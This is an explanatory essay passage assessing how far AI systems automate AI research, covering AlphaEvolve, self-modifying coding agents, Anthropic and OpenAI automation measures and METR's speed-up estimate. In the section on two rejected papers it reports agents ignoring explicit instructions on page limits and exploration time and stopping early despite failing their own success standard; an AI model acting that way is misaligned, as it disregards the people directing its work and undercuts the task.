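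The controller was an extremely narrow designer, able only to describe networks. The networks it designed in this test could only classify pictures, so none of them could replace it as designer, and the process stopped after one generation. In a second experiment, the controller designed a component for recurrent networks, which process sequences. Because the controller was itself a recurrent network, this component could have been built into it. That would have changed little, because nearly all the computing time went into training the candidate networks, and a better controller would still have needed that training to finish.

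People had also written the list of layers and connections from which the controller chose. In 2019 Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar found that picking from such a list at random, and dropping unpromising candidates early, did at least as well as a leading search method. The people who wrote the list therefore deserve some of the credit for the resulting designs.

### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, searches through computer programs, so it can propose anything that a programmer could write down. It has two main components, which *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) calls a generator and an evaluator. The generator is a language model that alters the better programs found so far. The evaluator scores the results, and it usually comes from the user. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which applies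 the system to encryption on Google's AI chips, describes a run in roughly these steps:

1. A human programmer writes instructions, a first version of the code and the evaluator.
2. AlphaEvolve picks earlier programs from its database and asks language models to change them.
3. It compiles the new programs and scores them.
4. It puts the best correct ones back into the database, keeps some variety among them, and starts again from step 2.

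*Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025), a survey of AI agents for science, lists data centre scheduling, matrix multiplication, circuit design and compiler-generated code among the system's applications. Improvements in all of these can help Google train its Gemini language models, and AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini. Google DeepMind reported these gains when it announced the system:

- A scheduling rule that recovers 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources on average.
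- A matrix multiplication routine that runs 23% faster and cuts Gemini's training time by 1%.
- A version of another routine common in language models, FlashAttention, that runs up to 32.5% faster.
- A simpler arithmetic circuit for a future AI chip.

The second gain is an example of a machine improving the process that produces its own successor, but the gain is small because the routine took up little of the training time. Making the routine 23% faster shortened training by 1%, so the routine must have accounted for about 5% of the total. Even if AlphaEvolve had reduced its running time to zero, training would have been only about 5% shorter.

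The next step in the loop is weaker still. Google could use the saving to train the next Gemini slightly longer, which might make AlphaEvolve slightly better at finding the next routine. According to Globaia, a group that publishes charts on AI progress, the computing power behind leading models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a 1% saving equals two to three days of growth. Google DeepMind called the gains moderate and said that each cycle took months.

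AlphaEvolve also cannot choose its own problems. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that mathematicians and other experts using the system spent many months finding the hidden constraints and the scoring that would lead it to valid solutions. They often learned what to ask for only after seeing its response to their first request. AlphaEvolve is better than people at finding fast programs for some problems, but only after somebody has turned the problem into a score.

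Other systems change the designer itself. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) surveys such experiments, including the Darwin Gödel Machine and AIDE². The Darwin Gödel Machine is a collection of coding agents that modify their own code, and it keeps new agents according to their scores on two programming tests. AIDE² improves the tools and instructions of an automated experiment loop. Both systems produce designers, as Good's argument requires. But parts of the Darwin Gödel Machine's search process stay fixed, and a high score on a programming test is only indirect evidence that an agent is good at producing better agents.

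### Claude on research tasks with a fixed goal

General-purpose language models now do this kind of search too. In June 2026, *When AI builds itself* gave results from a test that Anthropic runs on every new Claude model. Claude is given code that trains a small AI model and must make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

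Anthropic calls this superhuman, which seems fair for this task. But the figure of 52 depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code left, and code that engineers have tuned for years leaves much less. Anthropic therefore warns against reading it as a measure of how much faster the company can train its own models. The comparison with people is also incomplete, because Anthropic doesn't say how far a researcher would get in a week, or a team in a month.

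A second experiment left more of the work to the machine. Anthropic had a group of Claude agents work on an open problem in AI safety, namely how well a weaker model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97% over a combined 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000. Humans still chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells.

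Anthropic also tried to measure judgement directly. It collected 129 moments from real research sessions where the researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude only the session up to that point, and asked it what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the human had proposed the better step. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51% of the time and Mythos Preview 64%. On 127 other moments, where the researcher had made a strong choice, the models won only about 20% of the time. At those rates, Mythos Preview would give the better advice more often than not only if over two thirds of researchers' choices were wrong turns, and the real share is presumably lower.

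### How much of the work companies hand over

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that most existing data on this automation come from capability benchmarks, which may not reflect how much of a company's research AI does. They propose tracking other quantities, such as the share of research spending that goes to capital.

In September 2026, Anthropic published its own measure of AI's role in its AI research and development. It uses a scale from Epoch that runs from 0, for no AI involvement, to 5, for AI working with no human in the loop. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that at level 3, AI can do large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises. Claude led less than 1% of the work in February 2026 and 26% in August. Globaia gives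 the monthly figures from March to August as 1, 3, 12, 14, 22 and 26%. No part of the work reached level 5.

Anthropic built this measure and had Claude rate tasks using internal records such as Slack messages. Claude's ratings matched those of Anthropic staff exactly 59% of the time and were within one level 97% of the time. Two staff members rating the same task agreed exactly only 35% of the time. Claude's ratings are therefore probably no worse than human ones, but neither reliably separates "collaborates" from "leads".

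A more basic problem with using the index as evidence for the design premise is that it only records who does the work. A company may give a task to a machine that does it worse than its best engineer because the machine is cheaper or the engineer is busy. Claude could therefore lead 100% of the work without being better than the best engineer at every task.

The index also averages over very different kinds of work. In Epoch's map of 62 tasks at leading AI companies, AI typically leads in writing code, generating training data, launching training runs and reviewing code. Epoch rates choosing what to work on, deciding what to release and allocating computing power at level 1, meaning that AI helps people think but people make the decisions. Epoch describes these ratings as best guesses.

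OpenAI made a similar announcement that month in *Research acceleration* (2026). By its own measurements, the company now has an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its agents worked 3.1 days for every day that a human in its research organisation worked.

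According to the same document, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the *successful* tasks from the preceding six months that would take a human four to eight hours. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. "Intern" is therefore a reasonable word for the system, but Good had a more capable machine in mind.

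### Two rejected papers

Kirgis and his colleagues, 24 researchers led from Princeton University, tested AI agents on the parts of research that have no fixed score. They found two papers that other researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. They gave each paper's central question to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 in model credit, further credit for experiments, and web access. The original authors, who had spent months on the same questions, then reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

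The agents did all the engineering without human help, but both papers failed, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The reviewers rated originality highest, at 3 and 2 out of 4, and criticized unprincipled choices of data and conclusions that did not follow from the evidence.

The logs show that the agents proposed ideas close to the original authors' ideas, but rejected them after trying them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed course again. They stopped with hours left and less than half of the model credit spent, although their papers did not meet the agents' own standard for success. They also ignored explicit instructions about page limits and how long to spend exploring.

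A machine that judges designs well may still be poor at repairing them. The agents had to send their drafts to AI reviewers, which never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds of revision. The reviews raised many of the same problems that the human authors later raised, but the agents could not find a better design in response. They mostly added caveats and carried on.

Kirgis and colleagues note that two papers are a very small sample, and that the reviewers knew a machine had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. A second run on one of the questions, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own software for running agents, reproduced nearly all the failures, so the choice of model and software probably doesn't explain them. Many human researchers would also fail to produce a NeurIPS paper in six days, so the result doesn't show that the agents were worse than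 a typical researcher with the same deadline. But Good's comparison is with the best person, and the agents were clearly below that level. Both companies have since released stronger models, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the experiment with some of them.

Anthropic responds to this kind of result by arguing that AI rarely advances through sudden insights. Most progress, it says, comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. If people spend their time on the small part of the work that sets a direction, each of them can steer far more of it than before. This is a good argument that research will go faster, even if Claude isn't superior at the whole of design. But the research would still depend on people, so their speed would limit how fast it can go.

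### From a single task to the pace of research

The available figures for Anthropic get smaller as the thing measured gets broader.

| What the figure measures | Multiple | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of code that trains a small model, April 2026 | 52 | The code Claude started from |
| Code merged per engineer per day, second quarter of 2026 | 8 | 2024 |
| Research staff's own estimate of their output, March 2026 | 4 (median) | Working without AI |
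| Progress on well-specified tasks, October 2026 | 2 | March 2024 to October 2025 |

The comparisons have different baselines, so their ratios would mean little. Still, their order is what one would expect if AI greatly speeds up some parts of the work and has little effect on others.

The second and third figures are the weakest. Anthropic says that eight times as much code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. One reason, given in a LessWrong discussion of a post by Kwa, a researcher at METR, is that even instant coding could only double engineers' output if they used to spend half their time on other work and every piece of code still needs its share of that work. An eightfold increase suggests that much of the new code, such as the exploratory tools Anthropic mentions, is code that nobody would have bothered to write before.

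Anthropic expects that the true effect was somewhat lower than its staff estimated. METR (2026) had criticised a similar survey in the company's February risk report, citing its sample size, its framing and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers to such questions.

The last figure comes from METR, which studied Anthropic from August to October 2026 using internal data, benchmark scores of unreleased models and interviews. Globaia summarises the report, which was published on 5 November. METR thinks Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It attributes roughly 80% of the speed-up to AI, which mainly helped human researchers. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training a model.

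Part of METR's evidence is a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year before October 2025 and have gained about 29 a year since. Including other companies' models reduces the ratio of the later rate to the earlier one from 1.9 to 1.4. Part of the jump could be Anthropic catching up with its competitors, or the other companies may have tuned their earlier models more closely to the benchmarks. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

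The AI Futures Project converts METR's estimate into a speed-up of about 1.7 from AI alone. In the simplest model, where research is a series of tasks and AI does its share instantly, this speed-up means that the remaining tasks make up about 59% of the original work. Research also involves waiting for computers, so the 59% does not measure only human work.

Whether this is the beginning of an explosion depends on what happens to the pace next. An explosion requires each gain to speed up the next one, which is what Eth and Davidson's condition on r describes. A single doubling of the pace would only make later advances arrive sooner. Three writers for the publication Scheme point out that METR's results are consistent with both possibilities. According to the AI Futures Project, 2027 would bring as much progress as two years at the old pace if the new pace holds steady, and as much as four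 or five if progress is self-reinforcing. All six of its authors now expect a superhuman AI researcher during 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows down. Such a machine would meet the design premise. The six call their analysis highly preliminary, and much of it rests on METR's judgement of a single company.

### Designers that can do many other things

None of the strongest systems described here is specialised. Claude and the GPT models that do AI research also translate, write essays and answer medical questions. Even AlphaEvolve, which looks specialised, uses a general-purpose language model to propose its programs. Of all these designers, only the controller in neural architecture search lacked such breadth, and it did the smallest part of the design work.

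Language clearly helps a system design machines, as Good expected. A model that can read research papers, follow a vague request and interpret an error message can do many parts of a project that the controller of 2016 could not represent. But the later systems also had vastly more computing power and had learned from enormous amounts of program code, so comparing them with the controller can't show how much of the improvement came from breadth rather than scale. A fairer test would be to train two models with the same amount of computing power, one on all kinds of text and the other only on programming and machine learning, and then give both the same research problems. None of the experiments above did this.

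The weaknesses that Kirgis and colleagues found do not settle the question either. The agents were weak at knowing when a problem was solved, abandoning failed approaches and using the available time well. These skills are as useful to a historian as to an engineer. Agents might learn them from practice at AI research alone, or they might need much more varied experience.

Anthropic is more confident about the opposite direction, and expects that systems able to automate AI research would have skills that carry over to the rest of science. In the case it reports in most detail, however, the supervision method its agents found with small models did not carry over cleanly even to larger models of the same kind.
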